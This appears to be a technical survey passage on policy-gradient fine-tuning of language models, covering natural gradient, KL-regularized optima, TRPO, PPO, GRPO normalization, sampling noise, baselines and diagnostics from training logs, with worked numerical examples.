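Several papers bound how much reward a policy loses, compared with a better one, when the fit is imperfect. They do not bound how far an early-stopped policy is from the curve of penalized optima.

For the unpenalized natural gradient in continuous time, Müller and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward at time t is at most

KL(π*‖π₀)/t + the average of ε_s δ_s over the run.

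Here π* is an optimal policy, and ε_s is at most the root-mean-square error of the fit under the policy at time s. The factor δ_s is the square root of the χ² divergence between π* and the current policy. If the only best response currently has probability p, then δ_s is √(1/p − 1), which is 3 when p is 0.1 and about 1,000 when p is one in a million. A small average error in the fit can therefore allow a large loss when the best response is rare. In the one-feature example at t = 5, the first term is 0.46 and the misfit adds about 0.09, but the true shortfall is about 0.01.

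Agarwal and colleagues bound how far the best policy found in T updates from a uniform start falls short of a comparison policy. In the bandit case, their bound has three parts: an optimization term that shrinks as 1/√T, a term for estimating the fit from samples, and the root-mean-square error of the best fit. They measure this last error on the comparison policy's responses, whereas training makes the fit accurate on the current policy's responses. Converting one error into the other introduces the largest ratio between the two distributions, so the guarantee is weak when the current policy rarely produces responses that the comparison policy favors.

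More training doesn't remove this last term. *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2022) studies a close variant of the natural gradient for successive decisions. With step sizes that grow geometrically, the optimization error shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/√T, but the shortfall still levels off at a floor set by the quality of the fit. This floor is higher than the one in Agarwal and colleagues' bound, but the rate is faster and the size of each update doesn't have to be limited. With a constant step size, the optimization error shrinks as 1/T.

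Kerimkulov and colleagues prove a bound for the penalized flow in which an error made at time s has a weight proportional to exp(−β(t − s)), so a poor fit early in training eventually stops mattering. Müller and colleagues' bound for the unpenalized flow averages errors over the whole run with equal weights. The same difference appears in the hedging example, where a long enough penalized run with a fixed KL coefficient would recover from its early preference for hedging, while an unpenalized run recovers only by moving further from the reference.

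The reward model can also be limited to features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF with a linear reward model and a log-linear policy. If the best linear reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on every response, the paper's bound on the shortfall includes an extra 2ε that more preference data can't reduce. Early stopping and a KL penalty both inherit this error because both take the fitted reward as given.

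### What TRPO, PPO and Adam keep

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the closest of the standard methods to the natural gradient. It maximizes an estimate of the reward gain under a limit δ on the KL distance between the old and new policies. For small steps, the resulting update follows the natural gradient, scaled so that the KL distance equals δ. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the two updates are closely related for small steps.

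In a softmax bandit with exact gradients, an idealized TRPO update therefore stays on the tilting path, but the amount of tilt it adds varies. The KL distance of a natural step with step size η is about ½η²V, so setting it equal to δ gives η = √(2δ/V). With δ = 0.005, an update in the running example adds 0.149 to the tilt strength λ at the start, 0.127 at λ = 1 and 0.161 at λ = 2. Finding the coefficient therefore requires adding up these increments instead of counting updates. The reward scale cancels, because doubling the rewards halves the step size. In a neural network, TRPO approximates the natural direction with an iterative solver and shortens the step if it breaks the KL limit, and the limits of the policy class still apply.

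Proximal policy optimization (PPO) still limits each policy change but drops the Fisher matrix. It samples a batch of responses and takes several gradient steps on them. Its objective stops rewarding an increase in a good response's probability once the new probability exceeds the old one by a set fraction, often 20%. The first step on each batch is an ordinary gradient step because no probability has changed yet. After that, the same 20% cap applies to B and C, although C's advantage is three times as large at the start. The tilting path requires C's probability to grow by a larger factor than B's in every update, which the cap does not enforce.

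Adam, which usually carries out these steps, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. This slightly resembles dividing by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but it ignores interactions between parameters, and the square root changes the scaling. If C's logit is rewritten as ten times a new parameter, Adam's first step moves the logit ten times as far, an ordinary gradient step moves it a hundred times as far, and a natural gradient step moves it the same distance as before.

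Adam removes the ordinary gradient's bias against rare responses, but it also removes the size of the advantage. On the first update in the running example, it lowers A's logit by η and raises B's and C's by η each, so C again becomes no more likely relative to B. If we drop Adam's running averages and keep only the sign of each gradient, B and C keep their 3-to-1 ratio until the average reward reaches 1. At a KL distance of 0.297, this version has an expected reward of 0.97, compared with 1.03 for the ordinary gradient and 1.06 for the natural gradient.

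An update can resemble a natural gradient without cancelling the probabilities in the ordinary gradient. Nika and colleagues multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a fixed matrix built from the features, and prove that this update converges exponentially fast to the penalized optimum. But the matrix weights every response equally, however likely it is. With one feature per response, the matrix becomes the identity and the update is the ordinary gradient. The update still converges to the right policy with the penalty, but stopping it early without the penalty would leave the policy off the tilting path.

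## Token-by-token updates and many prompts

The softmax bandit treats a complete response as one choice for one prompt. A language model chooses each token separately, and a training run covers thousands of prompts. With infinitely small steps, exact natural gradient still passes through KL-regularized optima. Steps of realistic size move the policy slightly off the path of these optima, and the usual ways of training on many prompts tilt the policy much further on some prompts than on others.

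### The theorem for sequences of decisions

A Markov decision process models repeated choice. In each state s, the policy picks an action a with probability π(a|s), and the state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Müller and Cayci study processes with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

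Their penalty compares the policy with the reference in each state:

D(π, π₀) = Σ d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)), with the sum over all states s.

The weight d(s) is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s. The penalty therefore weights departures from the reference in each state by how often the policy visits that state.

Now let the policy start at π₀, with positive probability for every action, and follow the natural gradient flow of the expected reward R(π), without any penalty. The theorem states that at every time t > 0,

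π_t = the policy π that maximizes R(π) − (1/t) D(π, π₀).

The coefficient is 1/t, as in the bandit. The theorem assumes that every policy with positive probabilities visits every state. If the policy never reached some state, its choices there would affect neither the reward nor the penalty, so the optimum would not be unique. A softmax language model meets this condition in principle, since it gives every token a positive probability, so any continuation of a training prompt can occur.

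When responses have limited length and there is no discounting, D is the KL distance already used for whole responses. This is because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and averaging over responses weights each state by how often the policy reaches it. The token logits are another parameterization of the distributions over responses. Since the natural gradient flow doesn't depend on the parameterization, it follows the same tilting path as in the bandit.

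The proof has to deal with the fact that expected reward is no longer linear in the policy, because the probability of a sequence is a product of action probabilities. The penalty is awkward too. Müller and Cayci give an example with two states and two actions in which D is not convex in π. They get around both problems by describing a policy, as Karwowski and colleagues do, by how often it takes each action in each state:

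ν(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s).

Expected reward is linear in this state-action distribution, and the possible distributions form a polytope whose linear constraints require the flow into each state to equal the flow out. As a function of ν, the penalty D is the Bregman divergence of the negative conditional entropy, a convex function whose second derivatives give the natural gradient's measure of length. The linear-program version of the theorem therefore applies. Since no d(s) is zero, dividing ν(s, a) by d(s) recovers the policy.

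### How fast the cost of the penalty disappears

The same argument gives a better estimate of how much reward a KL penalty costs. The standard bound on the shortfall from the best possible reward is proportional to β. Müller and Cayci prove that for β ≤ 1 the shortfall is at most a constant times

t^c exp(−Δt), with t = 1/β.

Here Δ is the smallest loss of total reward from taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally, and c grows with the distance from the reference to the best policy. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent Δ, so no analysis could improve the exponential rate.

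In the running example, Δ is 1, the difference in reward between C and B. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 only halves the standard bound, but the actual shortfall drops from 0.020 to 0.00014. In a language model, the exponential rate may take much longer to appear, because a single poor token can reduce the reward very slightly, which makes Δ tiny.

The rate also shows the drawback of a fixed penalty when the aim is the highest possible reward. A small β leaves a small final shortfall but makes the penalized run converge slowly. When β is chosen to best balance these two effects, Müller and Cayci's bound on the total error shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of updates, whereas for natural gradient without a penalty it shrinks exponentially in the number of updates.

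### Finite steps leave the path

In the bandit, updates of any size stay on the tilting path, but this is no longer true for sequences. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) studies exact updates with no discounting and a fixed number of decisions, a setting close to token-by-token generation. Each update multiplies the probability of action a in state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and renormalizes separately in every state. Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.

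Let V(s) be the expected reward from state s, and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) the advantage of a token. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantages of a response's tokens add up to r(y) − V(s₁), the advantage of the whole response, because the expected reward after one token is the expected reward before the next. The change in the response's log-probability is therefore

η (r(y) − V(s₁)) − Σ log Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(ηA(s, a)),

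where the first sum runs over the states that the response passes through and the second over the possible next tokens. The term η(r(y) − V(s₁)) is exactly the tilt that the bandit update would apply. In the bandit there is only one state, so its normalizer is the same for every response. In a tree of tokens, different responses pass through different states. For small steps,

log Z(s) ≈ ½ η² × the variance of the next token's advantage in s.

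Compared with exact tilting, the update thus penalizes routes through states where the next token matters a lot.

This happens because the advantages are computed as if the old policy will write the rest of the response. The update also improves the later choices, but earlier tokens get no credit for this until the next update. Barua and Khodadadian prove that the expected reward from s rises by at least log Z(s)/η, so the routes with the largest penalties also have the largest guaranteed improvements.

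A tree with two tokens shows the size of the effect. The first token is L or R, at even odds. After L, the second token earns a reward of 1 or 0, also at even odds. After R, the reward is always 0.5. At a total training time of 1, the probability of R is:

| | Probability of R |
|---|---|
| Exact tilting, λ = 1 | 0.470 |
| One step of size 1 | 0.500 |
| Two steps of size 0.5 | 0.485 |
| Ten steps of size 0.1 | 0.473 |

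L and R have the same expected reward at first, so a single step leaves their odds unchanged, though it raises the probability of the good token after L to 0.731. If the step is split into two half-steps, the first raises the expected reward after L to 0.622, so the second half-step's update to the odds of L and R reflects part of this improvement. With smaller steps, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size.

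The policy after one large step is not on the tilting path. Its odds between the two responses that begin with L match the path only at λ = 1, but it gives R a higher probability than the path does there. Still, it scores only 0.002 below the optimum on the objective with β = 1.

Longer responses don't necessarily make the error worse. Averaged over responses from the current policy, the token variances along a response add up to the variance of the final reward. So the average penalty per update is about η²/2 times the reward variance, regardless of the number of tokens. For pass-or-fail rewards the variance is at most 0.25, so the total average penalty over 500 updates with η = 0.01 is at most about 0.006. The penalty for individual responses can be larger than the average.

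Large steps also become less useful. In the bandit, one enormous step puts almost all the probability on the best response. In the tree, it settles only the choice after L, and choosing L over R takes a second step. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H positions and a uniform start, Barua and Khodadadian bound the shortfall after T updates by

H log K/(ηT) + H²/T,

where K is the number of possible actions. The second term doesn't contain η, so larger steps can't reduce it. They do not know whether the square of H is necessary or comes from their method of proof.

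### Penalties on responses and on tokens

A penalized run can correct the finite-step error. Cen and colleagues prove that, with an entropy bonus, exact natural gradient converges to the regularized optimum for every step size up to a limit that depends on the regularization weight. Q in their update includes future entropy bonuses, and a KL penalty works the same way. In the tree, two penalized updates with β = 1 and η = 1 bring R to exactly 0.470, while two unpenalized steps of size 0.5 only bring it to 0.485. Within that limit, the step size affects a penalized run's intermediate policies but not the policy it converges to, whereas a run that stops early keeps the errors it has made.

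This depends on how the code applies the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares two versions. The sequence-level version penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, which gives the true gradient of the KL divergence over the whole response. The token-level version, the kind GRPO uses, penalizes each token only for the divergence at its own position, so it leaves out the token's effect on which states come next.

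In the tree with β = 1, a run with the token-level penalty settles with R at 0.442. The optimum of J₁ has R higher, at 0.470, because writing L leads to a further KL penalty at the second token, which the token-level gradient doesn't count against L. Zhang and Ba still recommend the token-level version for reasoning tasks, where responses are long and rewards are reliable, and report that the sequence-level version doesn't help there. But the β in a token-level training configuration is not the β of J_β, even at convergence.

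### A separate clock for each prompt

With many prompts, the natural extension of J_β averages both the reward and the KL distance over prompts. Its optimum tilts the reference policy's distribution over responses by the same λ = 1/β for every prompt.

Exact natural gradient does the same if every prompt has its own logits. If a prompt makes up 1% of the training distribution, its gradient is weighted by 0.01, but so is its part of the Fisher matrix, and the two weights cancel. Rare and common prompts therefore reach the same λ at the same time. Müller and Cayci also note that the natural gradient doesn't depend on the distribution of starting states.

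Sampling batches of prompts at random can give different prompts different values of λ. If each update computes the natural gradient only for the prompts in its batch, a prompt's λ is the sum of the step sizes of the updates that included it. For example, if each update has a 1% chance of including a given prompt and η = 0.1, then after 1,000 updates the average λ is 1, with a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.3. Going through a shuffled list of prompts a fixed number of times avoids this variation.

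Ordinary gradients cause much larger differences between prompts. They keep the weighting by prompt frequency that the natural gradient cancels, so the policy changes faster on common prompts. They are also slow where correct responses are rare, so training can have barely begun on a hard prompt when it has finished on an easy one.

No single β describes the resulting model. At best, if the responses to each prompt stay on that prompt's tilting path, the model is optimal for an objective with a different coefficient for each prompt. One more unit of KL adds β units of reward on a prompt with coefficient β, so moving some KL from prompts with a low coefficient to prompts with a high one would raise the average reward without changing the average KL.

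### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on an exact gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own step size (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*). For pass-or-fail rewards and a very large group, it multiplies the prompt's step size by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate on that prompt. This factor is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

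Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this idealized GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Combining this factor with the exact natural gradient gives a simple formula. Without the division, the natural gradient raises the log-odds of success at rate 1. With it, the rate is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Since p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the log-odds,

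dp/dt = √(p(1 − p)).

Now write p = sin²φ. Then √(p(1 − p)) = sin φ cos φ, and dp/dt = 2 sin φ cos φ dφ/dt, so dφ/dt = ½. The angle grows at a constant rate, and

p(t) = sin²(arcsin √p₀ + t/2).

The success rate reaches 1 when the angle reaches π/2, at t = π − 2 arcsin √p₀. That time is about 2.50 for a prompt that starts at 10% and 1.57 for one that starts at 50%. Every prompt with some initial chance of success reaches a success rate of 1 before t = π, whereas under the plain natural gradient the rate only approaches 1.

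By t = 0.5, four prompts with different initial success rates have reached very different tilt strengths:

| Initial success rate | Plain natural gradient (λ = 0.5) | With division | λ with division | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 2.58 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 74.0% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 3.07 | 0.33 |

The division equalizes the KL distance across prompts instead, at least near the reference policy. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large β, the KL distance to the optimum is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with normalized ones. The same holds early in training, when a prompt's λ is about t/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) and the quadratic rule gives a KL distance of ½t² for every prompt.

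Equal KL distances are not the most efficient use of a KL budget. In the table, the prompts that start at 50% and 90% reach an average success rate of 86.7% at an average KL distance of 0.102. Tilting both by λ = 1.27 gives an average success rate of 87.6% at the same average KL distance.

With graded rewards, the division also changes only the speed on each prompt, because it multiplies all of that prompt's rewards by the same number. Ten updates on the three-response example would reach λ = 1.33 instead of 1. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would keep all prompts in that batch at the same λ.

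Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate. They note that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the global maximum would answer every prompt correctly under either objective, although the training dynamics may differ. When a run stops early, those dynamics determine how far it has tilted the response distribution for each prompt.

### A shared KL coefficient does not restore a common tilt

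Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes an idealized GRPO with a KL penalty. Each round takes the mean and standard deviation from the previous round's policy, then finds the exact optimum of the normalized reward minus β times the KL distance from the fixed reference. The new policy is the reference tilted by

λ = 1/(β √(p(1 − p) + ε)),

where p is the success rate before the round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The process repeats until p stops changing.

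With β = 2 and ε = 0.00001, a prompt whose success rate starts at 10% settles at 26%, and one that starts at 50% settles at 76%. Their effective coefficients for the raw reward are 0.88 and 0.85. A prompt that starts at 90% goes almost to 100%, with an effective coefficient of only 0.006. As its success rate rises, the standard deviation of its reward shrinks, which magnifies the normalized reward and makes the same penalty weaker relative to it. Even a converged run with a single β therefore has a different effective coefficient for each prompt, and it can leave easy prompts almost unregularized.

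### How far real GRPO is from the formula

The sin² formula is an idealization, because GRPO doesn't use the natural gradient. With ordinary gradients and one logit each for a right and a wrong response, the division raises the rate of the log-odds from 2p(1 − p) to 2√(p(1 − p)). The training time needed to reach a 50% success rate is then:

| | From 1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 13.8 |
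| Natural gradient with division | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary gradient | 54 | about 500,000 |
| Ordinary gradient with division | 9.8 | 1,000 |

The division greatly reduces the ordinary gradient's delay on hard prompts but doesn't remove it. The success rate also no longer reaches 1 in finite time.

Small groups slow the extreme prompts further. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the arcsine objective describes the population version of the method, and that implementations usually skip a prompt when all its sampled responses get the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a finite group. It is the average gradient of the right responses' log-probabilities minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it is zero when the responses are all right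 or all wrong.

With eight responses per group, a prompt with a 5% success rate produces no update about two thirds of the time. Its average update is 54% of what it would be with a very large group, compared with 93% for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 69 responses per group at a 5% success rate and 11 at 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. The formula is also unrealistic as the success rate approaches 1, because nearly all groups then contain only right answers and produce no update.

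Experiments suggest that the division matters most once the prompts' success rates have spread out. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. For the first 100 updates, accuracy was about the same with and without the division. By update 300, the run with it led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. It also beat a run that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final differences between the three methods were no larger than the variation between random seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect on a 1-billion-parameter model, but that comparison lasted only 80 updates.

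These are differences in accuracy, and two runs with the same average accuracy can still have tilted individual prompts differently. Ge and colleagues also found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start, so training on one prompt had little effect on the others, but became increasingly coupled during training. Later in a run, a prompt's tilt therefore also depends on updates for other prompts, and one can't calculate it from that prompt's own step sizes and rewards alone.

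## Updates estimated from samples

An exact natural gradient step adds η times each response's reward to its logit, so it requires the reward of every response. In practice, training samples a few responses from the current policy and scores only those. These updates can be correct on average and still leave most runs far from the tilting path.

### The importance-weighted update

Suppose each update draws one response. The importance-weighted estimate of the reward vector is r(y)/π(y) for the drawn response and zero for all others. The policy draws y with probability π(y), so the average estimate for y is π(y) × r(y)/π(y) = r(y). If we replace the reward with this estimate, the expected change in every logit is the same as in the exact update.

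A single draw gives a very different result. These are the possible first updates in the running example, with η = 0.1:

| Response drawn | Chance | Change in its logit | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.33 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.1 | +2.0 | 0.451 |

The exact update raises the logit of C by 0.2 and its probability to 0.116. A sampled update raises the logit by 2 when C is drawn, which compensates for the nine draws in ten that leave it unchanged. Drawing A changes no logits because A's reward is zero.

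Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the average squared length of the estimate is Σ r(y)²/π(y). At the reference policy this is 43, while the squared length of the true reward vector is 5. The average grows without limit as the probability of any response with a nonzero reward approaches zero. For the earlier response D, which has a reference probability of 0.0001 and a proxy reward of 3, the exact update adds 0.3 to the logit, but sampling D once adds 3,000.

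### Why a correct average is not enough

The expected logit change is ηr whatever the current policy is, so the average logits over many runs stay exactly on the tilting path. Individual runs leave the path because each noisy step changes which responses the policy is likely to draw next. Drawing B, for example, makes B more likely to be drawn again and C less likely. If C's probability falls to one in a million, the average stays correct only because the very few runs that then draw C add 200,000 to its logit.

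In the example, draws of A change nothing and each draw of B raises B's logit by at least 0.1, so the chance of drawing C next shrinks roughly geometrically until C is drawn. Multiplying the chances of missing C at every step shows that in about 18% of runs, the policy never draws C and ends up always answering B. After ten updates, the policy has not yet drawn C in 42% of runs, and C's probability in those runs is at most 0.1. In the other runs, the first draw of C raised its probability to at least 0.45. Most runs are therefore far from the exact value of 0.343.

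By the earlier result on changing rewards, each of these policies is still the exact optimum at β = 1/(ηT), but for the average estimated reward rather than the true reward. In a run that never draws C, C's average estimated reward is zero, the same as A's.

Mei and colleagues prove that with importance-weighted natural gradient, every response, including the worst one, has a positive probability of ending up with all of the policy's probability. They assume a constant step size, rewards above 0 and at most 1, and no noise in the observed rewards. The result also holds for batches of any fixed size.

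The proof depends on how fast a response's probability approaches 1 when the policy keeps drawing it. If the other responses have total probability q_s at update s, the chance of never drawing any of them is the product of 1 − q_s over all updates. This product is positive when the sum of the q_s is finite. Under the importance-weighted update, repeated draws of one response make q_s shrink exponentially, so the sum is finite. If q_s shrinks only as 1/s, the sum is infinite and the policy eventually draws another response.

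Mei and colleagues show that, without outside information about which response is best, no algorithm in a broad class can both converge faster than 1/t and be certain to reach the best response. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best one. If each run independently fails 20% of the time, three runs will all fail only 0.8% of the time.

### Baselines change which runs fail

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to exact updates, but it matters when the updates are estimated from samples. If the rewards in the example were 1, 2 and 3, sampling A would raise its logit by 0.17, and some runs would converge to the worst response.

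A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before weighting the result. Subtracting it changes the expected update only by a constant, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. The usual baseline is the policy's current expected reward, which is 0.5 at the start of the example. A draw of A then lowers A's logit by 0.08, while a draw of C raises C's by 1.5 instead of 2.0. If B becomes dominant, its advantage, the probability of A minus the probability of C, is close to zero. Further draws of B therefore barely change the policy, and they lower B's logit once C is more likely than A.

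Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that baselines, which researchers usually justify as a way to reduce variance, can also affect which response the policy converges to. For two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, they prove that natural gradient can draw the worse response forever with any fixed negative baseline and any constant step size. With a baseline of −1, they ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy converged to the worse response in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

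They also compare pairs of baselines at equal distances above and below the one with minimum variance. Both baselines in a pair give the same variance, but the lower one makes the policy commit sooner. In an example with three responses, even the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong response. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards always leads to the right one, despite its higher variance, because every draw raises the best response's probability relative to the others. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing those rewards.

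*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that sampled natural gradient, with the current expected reward as its baseline, converges to the best response with probability one, and that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks as 1/t. The variance is still unbounded, so the paper attributes the improvement to the policy committing more slowly to the responses it samples. When the observed rewards are noisy, the proof also needs smaller steps for rarer responses and for those with rewards closer to the average, so the step size no longer defines a common training time.

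Convergence that is certain in the limit can also be very slow. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 responses and very noisy rewards, the second-best response started with a probability of 0.88, and the policy took about eight million updates to move away from it. The theory assumes that the baseline is the true expected reward, whereas GRPO estimates it from a group of samples.

Another solution is to draw responses from a different policy. Chung and colleagues prove that natural gradient converges in probability to the best response, with any bounded baseline, if the sampling policy keeps every response's probability from falling too fast. In the example, sampling uniformly would limit the change from a draw of C to 0.6. It would also remove the feedback, because earlier errors would no longer affect which responses are drawn. But with a language model, almost every uniformly sampled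 response would be nonsense.

### What smaller steps and ordinary gradients recover

The ordinary gradient multiplies each reward by the response's probability, which cancels the importance weight. In the example, drawing C raises its logit by 0.18, and the increase could not exceed 0.2 however rare C became. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that the noise also fades as the policy approaches a single response. With ordinary gradients, the policy therefore concentrates slowly enough to keep exploring, although even exact ordinary gradients take it off the tilting path.

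*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled ordinary gradient reaches the best response with probability one at any constant step size if no two responses have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies with linear features, under conditions on the features. These guarantees are of little use for predicting the outcome of a run of limited length. In simulations with four responses, *Small steps no more* found that all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10, but one of ten was still stuck after a million updates at a step size of 100, and three of ten at 1,000.

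Other papers bound the regret, the total reward lost by not always giving the best response. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) approximates the updates by a continuous random process. If Δ is the reward gap between the two best responses, a step size of about Δ² divided by the logarithm of the run's length lets the regret grow no faster than the square of that logarithm. Larger steps can fail when two good responses are nearly equal and many others are bad. As the bad responses lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but noise pushes one ahead before enough rewards have been sampled to tell them apart. By the time the bad responses have almost no probability, the better of the two good ones may have almost none either.

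*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for step sizes up to a limit proportional to Δ divided by the number of responses. This result is consistent with the failures Lattimore describes because the regret bound includes a term that can grow exponentially with the number of possible responses. The bound would therefore be too large to be useful for a language model, which has a huge number of them.

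Choosing a safe step size usually requires knowing Δ, but anyone who knew Δ would already know a lot about the answer. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (Lu, Aghaei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by decreasing the step size exponentially. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that natural policy gradient with estimated action values gets within ε of optimal with high probability. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁵ with constant step sizes and 1/ε² with adaptive ones, up to logarithmic factors.

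### The spread of stopped policies

With sampled updates, a training time determines a distribution over policies rather than a single policy, and each run gives one draw from that distribution.

Averaging the estimates from N draws divides their variance by N. If the noise is small, the errors in the logits add up across updates, and the variance of their sum at training time t is proportional to ηt/N. Halving the step size therefore halves this variance, as does doubling the batch, because both double the number of draws by time t.

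In the example, we can measure the spread through the odds of C relative to B, whose logarithm should have risen by exactly λ. A small-noise calculation with η = 0.1 and no baseline gives these standard deviations for that rise:

| Training time | Exact rise | Spread with 64 draws per update | Spread with 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

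With 64 draws, subtracting the current expected reward reduces the spread at t = 1 from 0.20 to 0.12. The spread grows quickly late in training because B becomes rare, so each draw of B counts for more. Noise also adds KL distance roughly in proportion to the number of updates, while a constant reward adds it in proportion to the square of that number.

A KL penalty makes old sampling errors fade, just as it does the effects of a mistaken reward. With β = 1, 64 draws per update and the same step size, a converged penalized run has a spread of 0.10, half that of the run stopped at t = 1. But that run takes about 50 updates to converge. If the unpenalized run also makes 50 updates, each with η = 0.02, it uses the same number of samples and has a spread of 0.09. In this case, the penalty has no advantage over stopping early with smaller steps.

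The small-noise calculation fails for very rare responses, even with large batches. A batch of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing D. If D appears once, its logit rises by 47 and the policy answers D almost every time from then on. Avoiding such jumps requires either a batch that is large compared with 1/π(y) or a limit on the size of each update.

Sampling also affects responses with equal rewards. The exact natural gradient preserves the ratio of their probabilities, so it does not restore the original ratio after chance changes it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model GRPO as a natural gradient flow with noise proportional to 1/√N, and find that correct answers are vulnerable to this random drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the effect to genetic drift, in which chance changes the frequency of genes that have no effect on survival.

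Ordinary gradients amplify these imbalances. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a small softmax policy with three correct responses. Even when all responses started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto whichever correct response it happened to draw more often. Two runs with the same settings can therefore stop at the same accuracy but prefer different answers.

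In language models, the number of responses per prompt (the group size) seems to affect the average path of a training run as well as the spread around it. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) predicts that the noise variance is inversely proportional to the group size, and tests this on three models with groups of 4 and 16. After correcting for this predicted difference, the measurements for the two group sizes still did not match. The share of prompts that gave no training signal also grew during the runs, most visibly for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

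Most possible responses never appear in any batch. In a softmax bandit with importance-weighted updates, the logit of such a response keeps its initial value, and its probability changes only because other logits change. Lochab and colleagues point out that correct responses much rarer than one per group usually lose probability in this way. In a language model, updates to shared weights can also change the probabilities of responses that are never sampled. If the sampled solutions that use algebra score well, unsampled algebraic solutions may become more likely too, including wrong ones. How much the probability of an unsampled response changes depends on how the network generalizes, since training never measures that response's reward.

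## Testing whether a real training run follows the path

Language-model training departs from exact natural gradient in several ways at once, so we can't determine from theory alone how far a run strays from the tilting path. Four tests can measure this. In order of increasing compute, they use the training log, log-probabilities at one checkpoint, log-probabilities at two checkpoints, and new samples from the reference policy.

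### The slope of reward against KL

The first test needs only the step sizes, average reward and KL distance, which training logs often contain. The reward gained per unit of KL between two logged points gives an implied β. On the tilting path without a penalty, the implied β is inversely proportional to the training time, and their product stays at 1 if training used the original reward scale.

Almost any run appears to pass early in training, because in nearly any fixed direction reward grows in proportion to time and KL in proportion to time squared. With the ordinary gradient in the running example, the product starts at 2.8 and reaches about 4.2 after 39 updates. A developer who uses Adam doesn't know the effective step size, so the starting value of 2.8 would be uninformative and only the later drift would count as a failure. The product can also drift when the run is on the path but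 the number of updates is a poor measure of training time. Idealized TRPO, for example, stays on the path but adds unequal amounts of tilt from one update to the next.

Early in training, the reward gain can be checked against the square-root rule, √(2V₀ KL), which doesn't depend on the step sizes. The ordinary gradient initially achieves 91% of the gain the rule predicts.

Both checks need logged points that are far apart. Between updates 10 and 11 of the natural gradient run, the expected reward rises by 0.061, but the standard error of the measured difference is 0.035 with 1,000 sampled responses at each update.

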